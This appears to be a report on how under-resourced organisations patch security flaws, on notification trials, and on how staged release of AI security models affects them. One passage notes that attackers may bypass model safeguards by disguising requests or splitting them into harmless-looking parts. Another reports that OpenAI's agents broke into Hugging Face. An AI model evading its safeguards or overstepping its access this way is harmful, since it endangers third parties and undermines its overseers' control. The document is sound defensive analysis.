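With the same 204 victims, education could have been twice as likely as everyone else to be broken into, or less than half as likely. The 68% in the last row is the American figure from 2023 and may not hold worldwide in 2026. The total of 1,000 is also uncertain, because Blackpoint found a longer list of 4,107 addresses among the attacker's files. If most of those addresses belonged to PaperCut servers, all the rates in the table are too high.

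Comparing rich and poor organisations would require the same division by size or budget, and would have to account for how many in each group had already taken their servers off the internet. These figures leave out any school that never exposed its server, although such a school may be the best example of a small organisation protecting itself.

These reports also miss attacks that nobody noticed. This affects GreyNoise's figures less than most, because it could watch the attacker directly, so a charity with no monitoring was as likely to be counted as a university with a security team. But Blackpoint could read the attacker's files only because the attacker had left them open, and more careful attackers may have run similar campaigns that were never discovered.

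Most other reports start with a victim noticing something, so they over-represent organisations with the staff or tools to notice. Huntress learned of its two cases because the victims were its customers. The intruders in the August attacks deleted logs, and PaperCut warned that a server without any of the known traces might still have been broken into. An under-resourced school might never find out that this had happened to its server.

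Failed campaigns rarely get written up, which makes AI-assisted attacks look more successful than they are. Investigators can also easily miss the use of AI, or suspect it where there was none, because an agent that breaks into a server can leave the same traces as a fast and persistent person. Without the attacker's own files, investigators at one of the 395 organisations might not have been able to tell which had broken in.

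## Trials of outside help for small organisations

A school may not know that its print server is out of date, but anyone who scans the internet can often tell. A researcher, government agency or AI company could therefore warn the school before an attacker gets in. Researchers have tested whether such warnings get flaws fixed by warning some operators, leaving others unwarned for a while and then scanning both groups again.

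### The Heartbleed emails

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory, was disclosed in April 2014 and widely publicised. Seventeen days later, researchers still found 588,686 vulnerable machines on the internet. They excluded devices with built-in software, 56% of the total, because the owners probably had no way to patch many of them. For the rest, they found 4,648 email addresses that networks publish for reporting abuse and split them at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April, listing each contact's vulnerable machines, and the second group nine days later.

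Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of the second group, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The email therefore gave the first group a lead of about 10 percentage points in the first day, which grew by only about 3 points over the following week. The second group caught up after receiving its own emails, and both groups reached about 57%.

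The 57% is the share of contacts that patched at least one vulnerable machine. Many of these contacts would have done so without an email, since more than a quarter of the waiting group acted within eight days. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), which reviews ten campaigns of this kind, instead describes the figure as the share of vulnerable machines that operators patched.

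Installing a patch a week sooner still shortens a slow operator's exposure by a week. But the experiment left out devices with built-in software, which small hospitals and utilities find hardest to update.

### Exposed industrial controllers

An experiment from 2016 comes closer to the water utility's situation because it included 45,770 industrial control devices that anyone could reach over the internet, like the pump controllers that attackers tampered with this July. The researchers emailed a warning directly to about half of the 2,563 contacts, sent nothing to about a quarter, and asked national cyber emergency teams to pass the warning on to the rest.

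After two days, 6.8% of the contacts who got a detailed email had fixed at least one device, compared with 1.7% where the researchers went through the country's own emergency team and 1.0% where they relied on the American team to spread the word. After two weeks, contacts who got the detailed email were three times as likely to have fixed something as those who received no message, though the rate had started very low. The experiment also covered badly configured firewalls and machines that attackers use to flood websites with traffic, and no message led more than 18% of contacts to act.

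The effect of the emails wore off quickly. By the fifth day, the contacts with faulty firewalls were acting no faster than before. A month later the researchers wrote again to half of those who hadn't acted, and it made no difference. Many who did act fixed only some of their machines. None of the five contacts responsible for devices using a power-grid protocol fixed any within ten days. All five were internet providers, which may have been unable to change their customers' equipment.

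### Two newer trials

*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found a larger effect. The researchers looked for PDF files that scammers had planted on other people's websites. They emailed some of the owners three times, ten days apart, and the rest only at the end of the study. The warned owners removed 29.6% of the files on their sites, while 6.1% of those on the other sites disappeared. Deleting a file is much easier than patching a server, though, and an owner can do it without fixing the vulnerability that let the scammer in.

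The newest result, in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, is less encouraging. Vallet and Monnier (2026) scanned the internet-facing systems of 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March, sent reports covering 43 of the organisations' domains, and scanned again in November. About half of the serious problems had gone, whether or not the organisation had received a report.

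| Trial | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without one | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 39.5% of contacts | 26.8% | 8 days |
| Controllers and firewalls, 2016, best email | up to 18% of contacts | about 7% | 2 weeks |
| Planted PDFs, 2024 | 29.6% of files | 6.1% | at least 20 days |
| French maritime sector, 2026 | 52% of serious findings | 54% | 8 months |

The maritime trial is too small to show that reports don't work. It compares 44 findings with 35, which gives a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points either way, so it could easily miss an effect as large as the one found for Heartbleed. Vallet and Monnier also don't report choosing the recipients at random.

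The long wait before the follow-up could also hide a benefit. If a report led a port to close a security hole in March that it would otherwise have closed in June, both groups would look the same in November, even though the port had spent three fewer months exposed. The trial does show that serious problems can remain after a clear, private warning. After eight months, the organisations that received reports still had 21 serious findings, including databases open to the internet.

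### Reaching someone who can act

Many warnings never reach the right person. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes an attempt to tell website owners about flaws in 35,832 sites. Only 5.8% of the reports reached the owner. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40% of the time. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still open to attack.

Hospitals seem just as hard to reach. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) covers systems that exchange medical images and patient records. The researchers asked a national emergency team to help warn the operators, but the team said this was not its responsibility. The researchers then emailed 550 addresses about 5,806 machines, often asking a hosting company to forward the message.

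Four weeks later, the number of exposed imaging machines had fallen by just 1.6%. The study had no comparison group, and thousands of machines had disappeared while nearly as many new ones had appeared, probably in part because their internet addresses had changed. Only 26 people answered the researchers' questionnaire, and 13 of them said their "hospital system" was a decoy for catching attackers.

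Letters can work much better than email. In a 2021 campaign that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos describe, 76.3% of website owners who got a letter corrected a faulty privacy setting, compared with 33.9% of those who got an email. The researchers had to look up the addresses by hand, which takes a long time for thousands of sites. Changing a setting is also far less work than updating a pump controller.

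Another option is for internet providers to cut off customers with vulnerable equipment until they fix it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this with a provider in *Tell Me You Fixed It*. Of the customers who were cut off, 86.6% fixed the problem, compared with 75.1% of those who only got an email. Both rates are high, perhaps because the message came from a company the customers already dealt with. However, a provider could hardly cut off a hospital the way it can a home router.

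National emergency teams may be more effective than their poor results in 2016 suggest. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) covers a flaw in nameservers, the machines that direct traffic to web addresses. The researchers contacted 168 national teams and published statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. Over three campaigns, operators fixed 54% of the vulnerable nameservers, which protected 98% of the affected web domains. The campaigns ran for much longer than two weeks and had no comparison group, so some of the fixes may have happened without the warnings.

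The difference between 54% and 98% probably arises because some nameservers handle many domains. When the company running one of them fixed it, every customer using it was protected without having to do anything. A small charity would benefit from that kind of repair even if it never opened a warning.

### CISA's warnings

Since January 2023, CISA has run a pilot that looks for internet-facing devices with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use. According to Campus Technology's *CISA's New Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot Helping Organizations Avoid Incidents* (2023), regional staff tell the owner which device is affected and how to protect it, and may be able to help do so. A call from a nearby official is harder to mistake for a scam than a stranger's email, and it lets the owner's technician ask questions.

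CISA sent 1,754 warnings in 2023. The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot* puts the share of vulnerabilities resolved at a little under half, if each warning concerned one vulnerability. That is much higher than the 18% in the 2016 experiment, but the two aren't comparable because CISA had no comparison group to show how many of the more than 800 repairs would have happened anyway. In Bitsight's scans, half of the known exploited flaws on internet-facing machines were gone within 174 days, and in the maritime trial about half of the serious problems went away without a report.

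CISA could test at little cost whether its calls lead organisations to patch. Its staff can't call all 1,754 organisations on the same morning, so they could call them in random order and check how many had patched before being called.

A separate CISA scheme warns organisations when a ransomware attack seems imminent. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the scheme has issued more than 4,300 alerts since late 2022, "potentially preventing" $9 billion in damage. That is about $2 million per alert, far above the British government's average for a significant attack, so the estimate seems to depend on the alerts having stopped unusually expensive attacks. Even so, organisations may respond faster to an alert about an attack in progress than to a list of old flaws, because the danger is obvious.

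CISA also offers free, regular scans to organisations that sign up. These organisations, like the customers of security companies, probably patch faster than average anyway, so comparing them with everyone else would overstate the programme's effect. The pilot's advantage is that CISA chooses whom to warn, so it can reach a utility that would never have signed up.

### Wiz's free AI scans

In September, the Google-owned security company Wiz began using AI to look for weaknesses in public services, hospitals and charities. *Scan for Good* (Luttwak and Nagli, 2026) describes how AI agents examine an organisation's public websites and applications, and how Wiz's researchers check the findings and help with repairs. Google DeepMind is a partner, and CISA provides guidance.

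The problems it found were serious:

- A national archive had left an administrator's key on a public web server, which let anyone read, alter or delete 8.8 million files.
- A rail operator had leaked a database that gave outsiders control of routes and schedules.
- A municipality's data service exposed personal, health and financial information about roughly 5,000 elderly residents.
- One hospital let anyone online control its mobile alert channel, and another had a booking site through which an outsider could take over a server.

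Luttwak and Nagli do not describe a missing patch in any of these cases. The archive needed different permissions and the alert channel needed access controls, so nobody had to wait for a vendor. The scans are therefore useful for finding weaknesses that faster patching would not fix, but their results give little evidence about whether the same organisations could keep up with a stream of software updates.

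Wiz reports that organisations have fixed "hundreds" of exposures through the scheme. A fix rate would also require the number of exposures found, the time each took to fix, and a comparison with similar organisations that Wiz hadn't scanned. The work was probably still worthwhile, because the archive and the rail operator were in real danger and Wiz helped with the repair instead of just sending a report.

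*Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* (Geller, 2026) reports that the scheme is also open to infrastructure operators that apply. Requiring permission is sensible, since few hospitals would want an AI agent testing their booking system uninvited. But a utility whose technician is too busy to read advisories may not have time to apply.

### AI tools from Anthropic

Some of the other AI help is better suited to organisations that write software than to those that only run it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) presents Claude Security as help for organisations outside that programme. A water utility usually doesn't have the code for its pump controller and couldn't install its own patch if it did, so the tool can help the utility only by helping the controller's maker.

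Anthropic has also started two programmes that are closer to the operators. In June it began offering models and technical support to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than half of the states have received them. This figure only measures access, so the number of flaws those governments have fixed with the models could be large or close to zero.

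The second programme began in October and works through eleven companies that infrastructure operators already use, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Dragos and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. This seems a better fit for a utility that can't evaluate AI tools itself, because a contractor or manufacturer can evaluate them for many customers at once. But Anthropic hasn't said who will pay for the computing, and Constantin adds that it is unclear how the companies will test fixes without disrupting the utilities. A utility that can't afford Dragos won't benefit from Dragos's better model unless some of the savings reach cheaper contractors.

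### How much work each kind of help leaves

Even a free scan takes the operator's time. In the queue model, a utility that can install 12 updates a month and already receives 10 has an average delay of half a month, and one extra job a month doubles it. If the utility instead moves some of its software to online services, leaving six updates a month to install, the delay falls to about five days.

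The calculation treats every job as equally urgent, so it understates the value of scans. A technician who learns that one of 20 waiting updates protects a controller that attackers can reach should install that one first. The utility would then be safer even if the average delay got longer. A scan that produces a short list ranked by danger is therefore much more useful than one that reports 200 findings.

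The main kinds of help leave very different amounts of work:

| Help | What the operator still has to do | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a flaw | Find the machine, work out a fix, install and test it | Staff may ignore it or mistake it for a scam |
| Report with a suggested fix | Check that the fix suits the system, install and test it | A wrong fix may stop equipment |
| Managed service | Pay the contractor, give it access and agree on downtime | One break-in at the contractor may reach every client |
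| Online service that the vendor updates | Move the data, then manage users and settings | One failure or break-in may affect every customer |
| Device that updates itself | Keep it connected and replace it when support ends | A faulty update may hit every device at once |

Attackers have already reached businesses through their IT contractors. In 2021, a ransomware gang exploited remote-management software from the company Kaseya to reach as many as 1,500 businesses, many of them small. Most were customers of contractors that relied on the software.

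A faulty automatic update can disable many organisations' computers at once. In July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, which is hardest for an organisation with one technician. Vendors can reduce the risk by updating a small share of machines first and checking that they still work before updating the rest. The owner of a pump controller may also want to choose when it restarts.

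These failures are rare compared with the flaws that small organisations leave unpatched for months. The patching data strongly support automatic updates for office laptops and browsers. For equipment that can harm people when it stops, having a contractor test the update on a spare device first may be worth the delay.

An organisation that moves its software to an outside company's computers may still have to patch it. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) covers firms that host many customers' websites on shared machines. Most of these firms believed that a security problem on one customer's site wouldn't spread to the rest of their systems, and many neither watched closely for abuse nor made customers fix it. A charity that rents space for a WordPress site may therefore still have to install WordPress updates, but it doesn't have to update a donations page that its payment company runs and maintains.

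Volunteers can do some of the same work as contractors for free. The CyberPeace Institute's volunteers do this for NGOs, and a similar visit to a water utility could take its controllers off the internet in an afternoon, a job that needs doing only once. Monthly updates are harder to hand to volunteers because someone has to come every month, know the equipment and answer the phone when a pump stops.

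### Can AI replace the missing technician?

Optimists argue that small organisations mainly lack expertise, which AI can now provide cheaply. A school's office manager could paste a security advisory into a chatbot and ask whether it applies to the school's print server. The chatbot could explain how to block outside access, check the new firewall settings and suggest what to do next. Five years ago, the school would have needed a specialist. Many small organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey were short of expertise, so the benefit could be large.

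Some older evidence supports this. In the month after Heartbleed became public, most of the vulnerable servers were patched, but only about 10% of the affected popular websites replaced the certificates that prove a site's identity. Of those that did, 14% reused the same secret key, which made the replacement pointless. When Google warned the owners of hijacked websites, a fifth of them cleaned up incorrectly at first, and attackers broke into more than 12% of the sites again within 30 days. A current AI model would probably catch many such mistakes if asked to check the work.

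But explaining a problem better doesn't necessarily get it fixed. In the 2016 experiment, detailed emails did better at first than short ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. At most 40% of contacts who visited the researchers' website, which had full instructions, fixed anything afterwards. Of the 93 people who wrote back, only two asked how to make the repair. Those who never replied may have been more confused, and an email can't answer follow-up questions as a chatbot can. Still, the instructions should have made more difference if a lack of them had been the main obstacle.

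Whether AI can help the utility keep up with updates depends on how the technician's time is spent. Suppose the technician has time to install 12 updates a month at three hours each, and the number arriving rises from 10 to 15 because AI is finding more flaws. To keep up, the technician has to cut the average to 2.4 hours, so AI must save at least a fifth of the time, or 36 minutes per update. If reading advisories and working out the steps takes an hour, a good model could save more than that. If it takes 15 minutes and the rest goes on arranging a shutdown, driving to the pumping station and testing the pump, the utility still falls behind.

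These hours are invented, and the real split will vary by equipment. For a website or a firewall, much of the work is knowing what to change, and an AI agent with the right access could make the change itself. For routers and controllers, the patching data suggest that the main obstacles are limits on downtime and updates that staff have to install by hand. Anthropic seems to agree. It said of its October programme that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

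An AI agent that can change settings needs a powerful account, which an attacker could steal. The agent might also misunderstand an instruction and shut off the wrong machine, and an office manager who relies on it for expertise would have trouble noticing. A contractor can supervise such agents for 50 clients and apply lessons from a mistake at one client to the others. AI may therefore help small organisations more by making contractors cheaper and faster than by replacing them, provided the contractors pass on the savings.

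AI could also help get reports to the right people, since most failures in the 2016 website campaign were failures of delivery. If 5.8% of reports get through and 40% of those lead to a fix, about 2% of all reports lead to a fix. If a model could find the right person for half of the sites, this would rise to 20% at the same fix rate. The real gain would probably be smaller. People who are easy to reach are likely to be more diligent, and the maritime reports had no measurable effect even though they went to named contacts.

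Organisations may ignore warnings if they suspect fraud or receive too many. In 2016, some recipients suspected fraud when an American university wrote to them in their own language, and the translated messages did worse than the English ones. Scammers can now also write convincing security warnings in any language. A school that gets ten AI-written warnings a week, most of them false or trivial, will soon stop reading them. A phone call from someone the school already knows, such as its contractor or a regional official, would be harder to ignore.

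## What the evidence implies for staged release

A vendor needs time to write a fix, and an operator needs more time to install it. AI companies try to provide that time through staged release, giving a capable model to selected users first and to others later or with restrictions. The water utility benefits only if fixes reach its systems before attackers get a similar model. In the meantime, attackers can use weaker models.

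### Who has access in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, Anthropic's strongest public one (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse, while security teams have to apply for Mythos. The safeguards on public models block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

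Since October, applicants have had three tiers to choose from. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | 2 weeks, currently longer |
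| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic recommends the first tier for most operators of critical infrastructure, so the water utility could apply today and expect an answer this week. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to the model. The June expansion of Project Glasswing added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, but probably few small ones. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town utility would not affect that many, but an attack on a company whose software runs in thousands of utilities might.

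OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). In OpenAI's own test, its security model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, at first to a small number of approved customers.

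OpenAI has also promised $1 billion over six months to help defenders with few resources, including water systems, local governments, community banks and charities. The money covers access to its models, training and technical support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September.

The American government mostly coordinates. In June, an executive order directed federal agencies to help infrastructure operators get AI security tools, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the order named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws and ranks them. It can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration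 hadn't said which agency would run it day to day. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the ranking could be useful. The ranking could especially help a technician with 20 updates waiting.

The government has a say in who gets the most permissive access, because Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with US officials. Since 30 November, vetted public-sector security teams have also been able to use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's US government cloud service.

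### What 90 days are worth

Suppose an AI company gives a model to vendors on day 0. They ship a fix for a flaw on day 30, and rivals or the public gain the same capability on day 120, so operators have 90 days to install the fix. If operators patch half of the remaining systems every *H* days, the share still open *t* days after the fix is

2<sup>−*t*/*H*</sup>.

The table also shows what happens if the company can delay the spread of the capability by another 90 days. The 369-day half-life is the Cyentia Institute's figure for network appliances.

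| Systems | Still open on day 120 | Still open on day 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 15 days | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Half-life of 90 days | 50% | 25% |
| Half-life of 369 days | 84% | 71% |
| Unsupported, so no fix exists | 100% | 100% |

Quick operators benefit most from the first 90 days. By then they have patched nearly everything, so the second 90 days barely help them, but that extra time halves the share of systems still unpatched at operators with a 90-day patching half-life. A longer head start therefore mainly helps slower operators who can still install the fix. It doesn't protect a hospital's discontinued scanner unless the hospital uses the time to isolate or replace it.

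The gap between the 15-day and 90-day groups in the share of systems still open grows before it shrinks. With no head start, every system in both groups is open, so there is no gap. The gap peaks at 58 percentage points about 47 days after the fix, then narrows to 48 points at 90 days and 25 at 180. A head start of about seven weeks would therefore leave both groups safer than no head start, but with the widest gap between them.

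Real patching slows down over time because organisations patch the easy machines first, so the example is too optimistic about quick operators. In Qualys' 2025 data, half of the records closed within about 17 days. A constant half-life of 17 days would have left about 2% open after 91 days, but 21% were still open. If the decline was steady from day 91 until the end of the year, another 90 days would have reduced the 21% only to about 16%.

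The example also assumes that vendors need 30 days to fix a flaw. Mosk found that Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported. If a fix arrives on day 110, operators have ten days to install it before the capability spreads. At the end of those ten days, 63% of systems in the quick group and 93% in the slow group would still be unpatched.

### Studying the fix with a weaker model

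Once the fix is public on day 30, attackers can study it with whatever model they have, as the PaperCut attacker did. They may therefore be able to attack before day 120, the earliest date the example has allowed so far. If they need five days to build an exploit, 79% of the quick group's systems and 96% of the slow group's will still be unpatched when it is ready. Restricting the strongest model for longer wouldn't change those figures.

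A fix also spares the attacker most of the search. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had to work through a large, unfamiliar program to find one flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anyone with the fix would only have had to notice the corrected safety check and work out why it mattered.

Building the attack can still be difficult. In this case an attacker would generally have needed a second flaw to get past V8's other protections, which GPT-5.6-Cyber also found. Weaker models therefore can't turn every fix into an exploit, and the value of a head start depends on how many they can:

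| Fixes that weaker models can exploit within five days | Quick group still open when the exploit arrives | Slow group still open when the exploit arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 50% |
| One in ten | 9% | 55% |
| Half | 40% | 73% |
| All | 79% | 96% |

These averages assume attackers get the remaining exploits on day 120. If weaker models can exploit half the fixes, both groups lose half the benefit of the head start, about 39 percentage points for the quick group and 23 for the slow one.

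A head start protects much better against undisclosed flaws. While only approved users have a model that can find a flaw, the vendor can write and test a fix without revealing the flaw. There are many such flaws. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that some of the organisations with early access found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Many were probably in the organisations' own systems, where customers have no fix to install.

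For the others, the vendor decides when to publish the fix, which also alerts attackers to the flaw. Saving finished fixes for one larger update would spare the utility's technician some work and give vendors time to test the update properly. But waiting leaves each flaw open to anyone who finds it independently, which becomes more likely as other models improve.

### How long the lead lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. If a gap of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, its lead would have ended between early August and early November, counting from the launch of Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic expected the lead to last longer, predicting in June that many other companies would have models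 of that class within 6 to 12 months, or this December at the earliest.

Each stronger model starts a new lead, because it presumably finds flaws that earlier ones missed. But the vendors' work uses up part of those four to seven months, and operators get what remains:

| Lead | Fix published | Days left to install it | Quick group still open | Slow group still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Day 30 | 92 | 1.4% | 49% |
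| 4 months | Day 110 | 12 | 57% | 91% |
| 7 months | Day 30 | 183 | 0.02% | 24% |
| 7 months | Day 110 | 103 | 0.9% | 45% |

Publishing the fix 80 days sooner helps operators almost as much as three more months of lead would. Vendors can hire people to speed up their fixes, whereas an AI company has little control over when its foreign rivals catch up.

The estimate of four to seven months may be too long for finding flaws in particular, since cheaper models have rediscovered many of the same flaws when people ran them repeatedly. It could be too short for ordinary criminals, who need time to learn how to use a new model. Hostile governments may already have capable models that no outsider has tested.

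Price also affects when attackers catch up. Once Glasswing members had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process). Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, a 68% drop in seven months. If prices kept falling at that rate, they would drop about sevenfold a year, and a search that cost $50,000 in April 2026 would cost roughly $1,000 two years later. This estimate is rough because it rests on two prices from one company, and a newer model may use more or fewer tokens for the same job.

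A foreign government might pay $50,000 to find a flaw in a pump controller that a few hundred utilities use. A criminal gang probably wouldn't, but it might pay $1,000. The price of a search can therefore protect utilities with unusual equipment for a while after the capability spreads. But operators who take years to install updates are the most likely to be exposed when searching becomes cheap.

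### Giving vendors the first turn

Staged release can start with different groups, and the choice matters a lot to organisations below the cyber poverty line:

| Design | What an organisation below the line gains | What can go wrong for it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors first | Fixes for software it already runs, without applying for anything | Fixes arrive faster than it can install them |
| Operators first | A chance to find its own weak passwords and settings | It has nobody to use the model |
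| Through service providers | Someone else runs the model and makes the repairs | It can't afford the provider |
| Wide release with safeguards | Immediate help with known flaws | Attackers get around the safeguards |
| Release tied to installation | More time for slow equipment | Rivals don't wait |

Glasswing began as a vendors-first programme. The case for this is strong because one team at a controller manufacturer can fix a flaw for hundreds of utilities that would never have found it. The drawback is that the utilities then have to install the fix, and attackers can study it because it is public.

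The programme also left out the vendors whose customers are slowest to patch. According to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026), the first members were mainly large technology and security companies. The partners named in April included a large bank, JPMorganChase, but no utility or specialist maker of industrial controllers. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports complaints from industrial suppliers and their trade groups, based on four anonymous sources. One said the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms".

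The suppliers had a good argument. Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted industrial equipment made by Rockwell Automation, and such equipment takes a long time to patch. In the example, a supplier that got the model eight weeks late, when Glasswing expanded in June, would publish its fix on day 86 instead of day 30. On day 120, 77% of the slow group's systems would still be unpatched, compared with 50% without the delay.

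Equipment that takes a year to patch is a reason to give its makers access earlier, even though early access wouldn't have got controllers patched quickly. Anthropic could reply that utilities also run Windows and web browsers, so they benefited from the April partners' work. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies with the model also need to know where to start.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. Dragos joined Glasswing to look for flaws in its own platform, which protects industrial networks, and Rockwell is in Anthropic's October programme for infrastructure. The October programme came six months after the launch, which is about as long as the lead over Chinese models lasts.

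Vendors and open-source projects also need help writing fixes. OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits on a project that sends maintainers tested patches instead of just reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458 (69%), which suggests that most were usable. About two-thirds of the findings have no patch yet, although some of those may turn out not to be real.

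### Giving operators the first turn

An operator can use a model to look for mistakes in its own setup, such as a controller that accepts connections from anyone. Correcting these mistakes doesn't require a published fix, so attackers learn nothing from the repair. After the July attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. OpenAI says teams found and fixed problems while the water kept running, but it doesn't say how many utilities took part.

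The conditions for access are hard for the weakest operators to meet. Anthropic's lowest tier requires a second proof of identity at login, and from 15 December this proof must resist phishing, as a physical security key does. EPA's inspectors found water utilities where all staff shared a single login. Such a utility would have to change how its staff log in before it could get help with the rest of its security. The rule is still sensible, because an attacker who stole the utility's account would also gain access to the restricted model.

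These models can also cause damage when nobody misuses them. OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face this year. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating the incident in August. OpenAI tells Daybreak users to keep the models away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. A large power company can comply by using the models on a copy of its control system, but a small water utility may have nothing to test except the pumps that supply the town.

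Another version of operators-first would warn operators about a flaw before the fix is public, so they could shield their systems. This works for a few dozen organisations but not for the tens of thousands below the line. If each operator has a 0.1% chance of leaking the warning, telling 50 creates a 5% chance of a leak, while telling 5,000 makes one almost certain. Telling operators to take a product off the internet, without explaining why, would be safer. Attackers would learn which product to examine but would still have to find the flaw.

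### Access through service providers

The utility doesn't need its own account if a contractor can use the model on its behalf. Anthropic allows this but must approve each service separately, which takes about a week. The contractor's staff must run the model and review its work, and the customer receives only the finished result. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services, and Axios lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can use OpenAI's models for customers.

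Approving contractors that serve many clients could reach far more organisations than vetting each one. Anthropic expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces would be 1% of the total. If each approved organisation were a contractor with 50 clients, 2,000 approvals would cover 100,000 clients.

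But most of the 2,000 aren't contractors, and the companies that Axios names sell largely to big customers. A school is more likely to depend on a local IT firm, so the design helps organisations below the line only if such firms apply. OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center comes closer to reaching these organisations. The centre shares security information and support with thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, so they already know whom to call. The pilot provides training and hands-on help, but starts with a small group.

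Even free help takes time to reach people. In 2024, Microsoft and Google offered rural hospitals free or cheap security services under a White House initiative. About three months later, under a quarter of rural hospitals were using them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House's free cyber* (2024). By July 2025, more than 700 had joined Microsoft's programme, according to the American Hospital Association's *Microsoft Plan to Help Rural Care Facilities Improve Cybersecurity Gains Traction* (2025). Joining may only mean taking a free assessment, so the number with better security could be much lower.

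The government began another pilot for rural hospitals, Project Lifeline 250, in October. Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, reports that the pilot could provide lessons for the whole healthcare sector. The pilot is too recent to have produced results.

OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion in credits within six months, which favours organisations that already have someone to start the work. If the whole sum were split evenly among America's roughly 50,000 community water systems, each would get $20,000. That would buy a lot of scanning, but the credits can't pay for a second technician or a new controller.

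### Wide release with safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards passed some high-risk requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic expected to divert some legitimate security work too.

The safeguards on Anthropic's public models hinder poor organisations less than they do security researchers. Anthropic says these models can review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts without special approval, and those are the jobs an office manager would most often need help with. The safeguards mainly block work such as building exploits, which a school has little reason to do.

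It is less clear how much the safeguards hinder attackers. The public model had a 1.5% completion rate in OpenAI's own test, but a determined attacker might get more from it by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Attackers can also buy resold access to a restricted model or use an open-weight one. Safeguards can therefore extend defenders' head start only until models without safeguards can do the same work.

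Once the capability has spread beyond a few companies, withholding it from defenders makes much less sense. In its cyber security action plan, OpenAI argues that trusted defenders throughout society should have the strongest capabilities because these are unlikely to stay with a few companies. The argument is convincing for defenders who can use the models, but giving every utility access would not by itself get updates installed.

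### Waiting until operators have installed the fixes

An AI company could instead wait to release a model more widely until most operators have installed the fixes that it led to. If the company waited until a share *x* of systems was still open, the wait after each fix would be

*H* × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*x*).

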